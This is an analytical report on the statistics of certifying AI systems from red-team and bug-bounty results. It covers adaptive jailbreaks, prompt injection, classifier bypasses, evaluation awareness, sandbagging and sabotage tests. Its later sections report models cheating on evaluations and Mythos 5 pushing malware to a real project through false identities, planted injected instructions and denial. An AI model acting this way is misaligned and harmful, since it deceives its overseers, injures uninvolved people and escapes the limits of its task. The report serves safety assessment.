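A skilled attacker makes each attempt depend on the last. She might notice that the agent becomes more helpful when a customer mentions a late delivery, and use that in her next ten attempts. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, however many messages it contains. If the March team worked this way, the retailer cannot use 300 as the number of trials in the rule of three and claim a bound of 1 per cent.

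The campaign may still be worth much more than 300 unrelated prompts. Let *q*1 be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*0 the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* independent campaigns without success, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*1)/(1 − *q*0)]^*n*

In Kaur's illustration, a red team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so one clean campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to match that if unsafe systems failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000. A second clean campaign lowers the ratio to about 0.01, but only if it starts afresh, with a different operator and no shared notes. Even then, two experts with the same training may have the same blind spots, in which case the second campaign adds less than the formula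 suggests.

The value of a clean result depends on the gap between the two probabilities. A team that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 85 per cent of acceptable ones is highly skilled, but five clean campaigns by that team give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one clean campaign by the first team. A team can succeed against an acceptable system if the scoring rule counts minor leaks. Given six weeks, for example, an expert might get one old order date out of almost any agent, with more effort than any thief would spend. Readers can't tell the two teams apart from a report that gives only the attack success rate.

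To know *q*1, the certifier needs a positive control, such as the ten copies of the retailer's agent with planted flaws. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, but that almost none report how often their procedure brings it out. She argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without that number. The certifier also needs to estimate *q*0 by running the team against systems already judged acceptable, which Kaur concedes is harder. An upper limit on *q*0 is enough, because it gives a lower limit on how much the clean result is worth.

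The control is itself a small experiment, so a team that finds nine flaws in ten copies might have a true success rate as low as 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With *q*0 at 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio for one clean campaign would then be 0.44 instead of 0.11. A certifier who relied on 0.11 could therefore overstate the evidence by a factor of four. Kaur adds that *q*1 will be too high if the real system recognises the test and behaves differently as a result.

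### Failures too rare to wait for

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced the problem of rare failures decades before anyone red-teamed a language model. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10^10 hours. A laboratory running one copy would wait on average more than a million years to see a failure, and one running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years.

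Butler and Finelli also examined whether statisticians could shorten testing by predicting when a program will be good enough. Each time programmers repair a bug, the next one takes longer to find, and the prediction extends that trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at the first stage, on 11 per cent after the next repair, and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. Butler and Finelli projected that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. An AI developer who attacks a model, trains away the weaknesses and attacks it again has the same difficulty. Weaknesses take longer to find in each round, and the rounds needed to show that failures are extremely rare would take too long to carry out.

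Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a broader range of evidence. They considered testing, records of reliability growth, redundant designs and good engineering practice, and found that each had a limit on how strict a requirement it could support. Combining them supported a stronger claim, but often one still several orders of magnitude too weak.

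In 2016, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. RAND puts US road deaths in 2013 at 32,719 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to match that rate with 95 per cent confidence. This is the rule of three again, since three divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

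The same numbers can arise for an ordinary chatbot. Suppose an operator handles a million exchanges a day and wants to show that the chatbot will average less than one seriously harmful exchange a year. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 1.1 billion clean trials, equal to three years of traffic.

Computers can run tests on a language model much faster than cars can cover miles, so a billion trials may be possible. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing may be feasible for a system that receives few inputs and can be tested far faster than it is used. But a person or program has to judge whether each answer was right. A judge that raises one false alarm in a million would flag about 1,100 harmless exchanges for people to examine, and a judge that misses half of the real failures would double the upper bound. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation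 of ultra-high dependability…* and found the basic message still valid. Low-cost simulation had made long tests easier, but it had shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the judge of correct answers were trustworthy.

They also complained that people quoted their work as if it set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The work showed how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given claim at a given level of confidence, and left readers to decide whether that much was feasible. Strigini (2025) added in workshop slides that stating the argument in probabilities can show that a claim is outlandish even though a more modest version could be defended.

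### Evidence from before the test

The figure of 275 million miles is based on the assumption that the researchers know nothing about the car except how far it has gone without a fatal crash. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected to this assumption in December 2025, in a message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The contributor wrote that nobody would build a self-driving car without taking many precautions first, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

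The same reasoning applies to the retailer. Suppose that, before any test, engineers have restricted the agent's database account and are 90 per cent sure that it can't reach strangers' records. If they are wrong, one attempt in a thousand will succeed. After 520 clean trials, the chance that they were wrong falls from 10 per cent to 6, and the expected failure rate is about one in 16,000. The rule of three alone gives an upper bound of one in 174.

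Most of that improvement comes from the engineers' 90 per cent confidence, because the expected rate was already one in 10,000 before the test began. If they were overconfident, the result is too optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) think evidence of careful engineering bears on the chance that a system has no faults of the relevant kind, but they found little hard data on how often good practice achieves this, and noted that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out false. A certificate that relies on such a prior needs to state it and justify it.

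### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Counting failures discards information, because a model's responses vary from one try to the next and a refusal on the first try may hide a small chance of compliance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to bypass their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each question, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Two of the models changed places in the safety ranking after 1,000 samples, so a test with one response per question may even rank models in the wrong order.

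Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure these small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity so that it produced harmful replies more often, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as 1/200. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95 per cent of the time. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with ten to twenty times fewer samples.

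Kaur's limit assumes ordinary trials at the system's own harm rate, so it doesn't apply to this method. But the testers need access to the inside of the model, which a red team using a chat window does not have, and the altered version has to misbehave in the ways that the original would. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

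A tester has to extrapolate to say anything about questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, first estimate an elicitation probability for each question in a small test set, which is the chance that the question produces the bad behaviour on any one try. Then they look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the set gets larger. In extreme value theory, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability in sets too large to test.

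As an invented example of the line, suppose the worst question in a typical hundred produces harm once in a million tries, and the worst in a typical thousand does so once in 10,000. The probability has risen from 10^−6 to 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On the straight line, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then produce harm about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who asked the first thousand questions once each would almost certainly have seen no harm.

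Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 questions for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the most dangerous question in a set, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

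The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Most of the tests also used a stand-in for harm that takes little computation, such as the probability that the model would write one particular sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers and checked each for a telltale keyword, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst question would succeed on more than half of its tries.

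The method works only if the test questions and the later ones come from the same source and the test set is large enough to show the shape of the tail. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, object more generally that any prediction of overall reliability from test statistics depends on an assumption about how errors are distributed, and that testing cannot fully check this assumption. Jones and colleagues checked their predictions over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand questions to the billions that a popular model receives means extrapolating over six or more. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may change their questions to suit the model.

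If the forecast puts the worst question well above the acceptable level, a certification body has a reason to refuse a certificate even though every tested response was clean. A tenfold error may matter more when the forecast is just below that level, because a typical underestimate would mean that the system actually exceeds it.

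## Attacks that were not tried and systems that have changed

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt. These attackers change their approach each time the system refuses, and once an approach works, they keep using it.

A failure rate per message therefore understates the danger from a thief with a reusable attack. Suppose one ordinary message in 50,000 gets the retailer's agent to reveal a stranger's address. A thief whose message works nine times out of ten succeeds 45,000 times as often.

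Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For one generation of these filters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 red-team queries, or about one in 53,000. Four of the 13 were universal, meaning that a single strategy got answers to every forbidden question in the test, at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. The low rate of bypasses per query doesn't measure the risk from someone who already has one of those four strategies.

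Tests that use a fixed list of attacks miss attackers who revise their requests in response to the model's replies. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made nearly 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises on each of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and at most 0.17 per cent succeeded. When a second AI model revised the requests based on the replies, the most effective method succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent on Fable 5. These attempts can include many messages, so the rates are not comparable per message, but attackers care more about getting an answer than about how many messages it takes.

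Other researchers have found similar gaps. Adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that kept the success rate of a fixed attack near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50 per cent against defences that had done well on fixed tests, though the 40 cases used were selected because they were vulnerable.

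Human red teams adapt, but they also overlook things. In 2025 OpenAI trained a program to attack its web-browsing agent by prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, as the thief did with the delivery notes. OpenAI said the program found strategies that "did not appear in our human red teaming campaign" (Fortune, 2025). Premise 2 requires the attacks tried in testing to represent all the attacks to come, and those tried by OpenAI's human testers did not. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge that it expects to work on for years.

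### What effort can support

When a red team's attacks fail, a certifier can draw the narrower conclusion that a team with that skill, access and time found no problem of a given severity. In the retailer's case, the conclusion might be that five professional red teamers who had a copy of the agent's instructions spent a total of 200 hours and found no way to make it reveal another customer's records.

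To decide whether that is reassuring, the insurer has to compare the team's effort with the effort real attackers will make. Suppose the agent has a weakness that takes people of this skill an average of 1,000 hours to find, and that the search times follow an exponential distribution, as they appeared to in the Chalmers experiment. The probability that the team would miss the weakness in 200 hours is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. If 500 equally skilled outsiders then spend ten hours each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − e^(−5), which is over 99 per cent. Once one person has found it, others can copy the attack.

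The access testers have can matter as much as the hours they spend. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025. AISI had prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response.

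By the end, AISI judged that developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing one. When a team with this much access finds no bypass, the result supports a stronger claim than the same result from a team with an ordinary account. A bypass found with this much access is also less alarming than one found by a stranger through the public website.

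The claim also has to specify which harm it covers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at AISI, says it takes five hours to get past safeguards on biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A company that advertised the five-hour figure for its safeguards in general would overstate the time needed for other harmful content by a factor of thirty.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

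The best-documented case of a clean result followed by a failure began with a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe inviting 405 people to attack a prototype of Anthropic's filters, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. They spent more than 3,000 hours over two months (the best estimate is 4,720). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

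In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their bypasses to be universal and another to be borderline.

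Anthropic reworked the filters between the two exercises because the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic and cost too much to run. The improved filters raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic built them from a smaller model, with rules covering only chemical weapons, and used them to guard a later version of Claude. Sharma and colleagues had replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts against filters built by the improved method. Those filters did even better than the prototype, but Sharma and colleagues cautioned that the result might not be representative because the red teamers had been attacking a different system.

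The prototype may have been stronger, and Anthropic may have given up some of that strength to make the filters usable, but the figures do not establish this. If people found a universal bypass once in 3,700 hours on average against either system, an exercise of 4,720 hours would still find none 28 per cent of the time. The tasks also differed. The demo had fewer questions, and an automatic grader let participants check their answers as they went, whereas most bounty participants got feedback once and then had one more try.

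Anthropic points out that the grader made the demo easier than real life, since a criminal would have to carry out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week, while in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. These are fair reasons not to treat the demo as a forecast of misuse, but they do not justify drawing conclusions about the later system from the bounty.

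Both exercises counted only universal bypasses as full success. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a bypass that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine of the bounty reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail. Sharma and colleagues chose the universal standard because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps in a row. That standard suits the threat they were addressing, but it would not work for certifying the retailer's agent, since a single leaked address may put a customer in danger.

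Cunningham and colleagues put four later designs through similar bounties, with eight questions each. The table adds their results to the first two.

| System attacked | Effort | Bypasses covering every question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public demo, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | Four, one of them judged universal |
| "Last-generation" filters | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours each on average |
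| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty; experts outside it found some |
| Production version | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | None |

The two-stage filter is a second case of a system that was broken after a clean bounty. Specialists outside the programme found universal bypasses in the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production version has the best record in the table, with one serious but not universal bypass, which took 30 hours to find. But that is less than half the hours of the first bounty, and one bypass is a small count. If the production version were no stronger than the last-generation filters, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of finding so few serious bypasses in 198,000 queries. That estimate treats the queries as independent,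 which a red teamer's are not.

### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

Searching can also find a kind of failure that earlier testers were not looking for. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can use a computer and log in to websites on a user's behalf. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks before the launch. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used the findings to make fixes.

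The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access, and later attacked the released product. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the product's protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

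NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but gives no technical detail, so the specifics come from OpenAI's account. OpenAI credits the discovery to a team that combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, it could truthfully have reported finding no exploitable flaw. Its hours and access would have been much the same as those of a team that looked a little longer.

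### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST researcher Apostol Vassilev argues that no amount of testing and repair could make a set of guardrails complete. Vassilev adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

He begins with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can make a longer unacceptable prompt by adding harmless words to a shorter one. He represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

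1. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Some unacceptable prompts therefore cannot be printed by any program that short.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this fact about at least one prompt. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
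3. This search program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore never verifies any statement of this kind, although infinitely many of them are true.

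Vassilev concludes that no policy can stop every adversarial prompt. If so, no one could truthfully certify that a system with finite guardrails will withstand every attack.

But the proof does not establish this. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter does not need that length to block the prompt. The theorem would apply even to a filter that refused every prompt and so let no attack through. Vassilev offers a second version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a list could in principle sort every one correctly, but it would be too large for anyone to compile.

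His conclusion may still be true, and experience supports it better than the theorem does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the institute found universal bypasses in every system it tested. Even if some attack always exists, the difficulty of finding it can vary greatly, as it does with guessing passwords. At a thousand guesses a second, someone could try every password of six lowercase letters in under four days, but would need more than a trillion years for sixteen random ones.

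AISI also compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the time experts needed to find a universal bypass for biological misuse. Davies describes a rise from ten minutes to seven hours. Both models could be bypassed, so a certifier who checked only whether an attack existed would have rated them equally. Vassilev accepts that his proof gives attackers no method for finding an attack, and that new rules make their work harder because prompts that beat the old policy may fail against the new one.

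A certificate could therefore state how much effort an attack is likely to take. Seven hours is about one working day, which might deter a teenager but not an organised group. Once someone publishes the attack, others can use it without that effort. The certifier has to decide how much effort is enough, given the harm an attack could cause, and has to find out when someone has succeeded.

### When a result expires

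Even a sound claim about effort applies only to the system the team attacked. A newer version of a model may be more vulnerable. Franco ran two types of attack in full against three Anthropic models. They succeeded in 2.72 per cent of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent on its successor, Fable 5.1. He used a different AI model as the attacker in the later round, which may explain some of the rise.

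The weak points also changed from one model to another. Opus 4.8 was vulnerable on technical requests, such as those about ransomware, where attacks on both Fable models had a success rate near zero. On requests involving psychological manipulation, persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 in 45.6 per cent of attempts. A team that tested each new version only with the attacks that had worked on the last one could miss the new weaknesses.

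A result can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Suppose the retailer had launched its agent with permission to read the order database but not change it, and the red team had tried 300 times to get the agent to change a stranger's delivery address. Every attempt would have failed because the database accepted no changes from the agent. That result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way about whether the model would resist such attacks if it could change the database.

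In May the retailer gives the agent write access so that customers can correct their own addresses. The model, instructions and filter are unchanged. If the team also tested whether the agent would disclose records, those results still have some value, but they provide no evidence about changes to records. A successful attacker could already learn where a customer lived and can now redirect her parcels too. An honest misunderstanding could also corrupt an order, which was impossible in April.

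Some changes deserve a full new test and others only a quick check. The table gives a reasonable division for the retailer's agent.

| Change | What the March result is still worth | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Little, as evidence about safeguards | Repeat the full exercise |
| Reworded instructions or an adjusted filter | Something, if the change is small | Rerun the March attacks and add a short fresh campaign |
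| New tool or source of text, such as customers' attachments | Nothing about the new route | Attack through the new route before launch |
| Wider permissions, such as read to write | Nothing about the new actions | Have an independent team test those actions before launch |
| Memory that lasts between conversations | Less as the memory fills | Test with a used memory, and repeat at intervals |
| Permission removed | Nearly everything | Confirm that the database rejects the action |
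| New attack published, system unchanged | Nothing about that attack | Try it at once |

The last row of the table involves no change to the agent, so a scheme that monitors only the retailer's software would miss it.

### Certifying a configuration

If changing a system's permissions can invalidate a test result, a certificate for "the model" covers too much. In the opinion article *Safe, as They See It*, Brinsa (2026) argues that approval should attach to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. He compares an assistant that drafts emails for someone to review with one that can send them and open attachments. Both may use the same model, but an attacker who takes over the second can do far more with it. He would reopen an approval when an agent gains access to a business's live database, or when someone discovers that a supposedly contained agent can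 reach the internet.

Some of the failures found in tests of Claude and ChatGPT lay outside the model, so a certificate that covered only the model would have missed them. One report in Anthropic's bounty looked like a universal bypass until Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which released some text after the filter had flagged it. AISI found gaps in how OpenAI had set up its products that could let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

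Tests of the model alone are still useful. If experts cannot get a dangerous capability out of a model without safeguards, every business that builds on it can use that result instead of repeating the tests. Each business would then test only the instructions, tools, filters and permissions it had added. The certificate could also cover a range of configurations, such as any wording of the instructions, as long as the agent has read-only access. Testers would need to try the riskiest combinations within that range.

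The retailer has a reason to call every change minor, because new tests cost money and delay launches. Brinsa would allow a targeted check after a narrow change but require an independent assessment after a large increase in autonomy, under criteria published in advance. The retailer may not know about some changes. If it rents the model over the internet, the developer can replace the model without changing its name, so the contract has to require notice or let the retailer keep the tested version.

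If every change to a system suspended its certificate, companies would have a reason to delay security repairs. OpenAI, for example, repaired ChatGPT Agent within a business day, and the repair changed the system that CAISI had tested. A certification body could instead allow urgent security repairs at once, mark the certificate as provisional, and require tests of the repaired system within a fixed number of days.

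## Models that behave differently under test

Suppose the retailer changes nothing after March, so customers use the same agent the red team attacked. The clean result can still be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it does with customers. The ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, seems to be growing. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better at this than earlier models, and the later Mythos Preview appears more aware than Opus 4.6.

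Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. It matters most in capability tests, where a model could pass by failing at a dangerous task it is able to do. In tests of safeguards or alignment, the result is misleading if the model behaves well only while being tested. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have rewarded caution whenever a text looks like a test.

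### The limit on what a pass can prove

Let *d* be the probability that an unsafe model recognises the whole test and therefore behaves well from start to finish. In that case it passes. Otherwise it passes with some probability *b*, which shrinks as the testers add prompts. Its total chance of passing is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

The likelihood ratio of a pass is this probability divided by the chance that an acceptably safe system passes, which is at most 1. Extra prompts can reduce *b* towards zero but don't change the first term, so the ratio can never fall below *d*.

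If *d* is 0.3, a pass reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The table assumes that an unsafe model does harm in 1% of its responses when it has not recognised the test, and that a safe model always passes.

| Chance of recognising the whole test | Ratio after 300 clean prompts | Ratio after 3,000 | Chance the system is unsafe after 3,000, starting from 50% |
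|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 47% |

The 2,700 extra prompts in the third row make almost no difference. A certifier who wants a ratio of 0.1 can't get it from this test, however many prompts it uses.

A model weakens a test much less if it recognises prompts one by one than if it recognises the whole exercise. Suppose it recognises each prompt independently with probability *e*, and behaves well only on those it recognises. Its harm rate in the test falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *e*), so the testers need about 1/(1 − *e*) times as many prompts. At a harm rate of one in a hundred, keeping the chance of false certification below 5 per cent takes 299 clean trials if the model recognises none of the prompts, 427 if *e* is 0.3, and 2,995 if *e* is 0.9. The extra prompts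 add expense but restore the test's reliability, unless the model recognises exactly the prompts on which it would otherwise do harm.

The forty customers on one street in the retailer's practice database could reveal that every message is part of a test, while odd wording would reveal this only for the message it appears in. The certification body would therefore gain more from a believable database than from another thousand messages. A second test with different clues would also help. If the model had an independent 30 per cent chance of recognising each test, it would recognise both 9 per cent of the time, so the lowest possible ratio for passing both would be 0.09. The true figure is probably higher, because a model that is good at spotting one simulated shop is probably good at spotting another.

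Nobody has measured *d* directly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Using 0.29 as *d* in the formula would be a mistake, because a model may consider that possibility without changing its behaviour, or may respond to clues that it never mentions.

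### Tests for sabotage and cheating

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, AISI gave four Anthropic models the role of a research agent inside an AI company. In each of 297 scenarios, the model carried out a whole task without human help. AISI found no spontaneous sabotage. Automated graders flagged a few cases, which human reviewers attributed to grading errors.

AISI also gave the models tasks in which an earlier agent had already begun a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent, and Opus 4.6 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI regards these tests as less direct evidence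 because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. But they show that a model with a clean record on the first test can still sometimes continue sabotage that is already under way.

If the 297 scenarios were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of spontaneous sabotage below about 1 per cent. However, all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real deployment data when AISI asked them to. This doesn't show that they did so unasked, or that doing so changed their behaviour, but it means nobody can assume *d* is close to zero. AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

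An experiment from 2025 gives better evidence that awareness changes behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model remarked more often in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, and a certifier could not tell how much from the 0.4 per cent figure alone.

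Capability scores can also come out too high when a model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is out of scope or against the rules. In AISI's hacking exercises, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the scoring software. When a configuration error made one exercise impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so AISI infers that cheating depends substantially on how a model was trained, and not only on how capable it is.

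When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no cheating has got into its published results, but its automated monitor can miss cases, so its counts of cheating are minimums.

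AISI adds that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR did not consider its June 2026 figures for the model robust. Cheating can leave an evaluator with several incompatible scores. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. Its score is 40 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 60 per cent if they count as successes, and 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. None of these is obviously right, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has demonstrated some skill, though not the one the task was meant to measure.

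### Mythos 5 attacks a real project

Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model that only approved organisations can use. Before releasing it in June 2026, Anthropic judged its behaviour in alignment tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for resistance to prompt injection.

The following month AISI ran two hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

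In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found a public project unrelated to the exercise, and submitted malicious code to it. It invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code, emailed the maintainers under false names, and hid instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them. A member of the public grew suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) excerpts, it then posted support from a second account, timed to look independent. The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

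Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* recounts that during the attack, the model first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, then went back and forth over whether its surroundings were simulated. Eventually it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued. The AI Security Institute said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

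The task may have encouraged some of this. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into thinking that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. But in some runs it had everything it needed for the intended solution and still went outside the task's limits.

### Anthropic changes its mind

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models had broken into real systems after a contractor mistakenly connected hacking exercises to the internet. Anthropic initially considered these closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation and so seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise.

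In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that reading. It now thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

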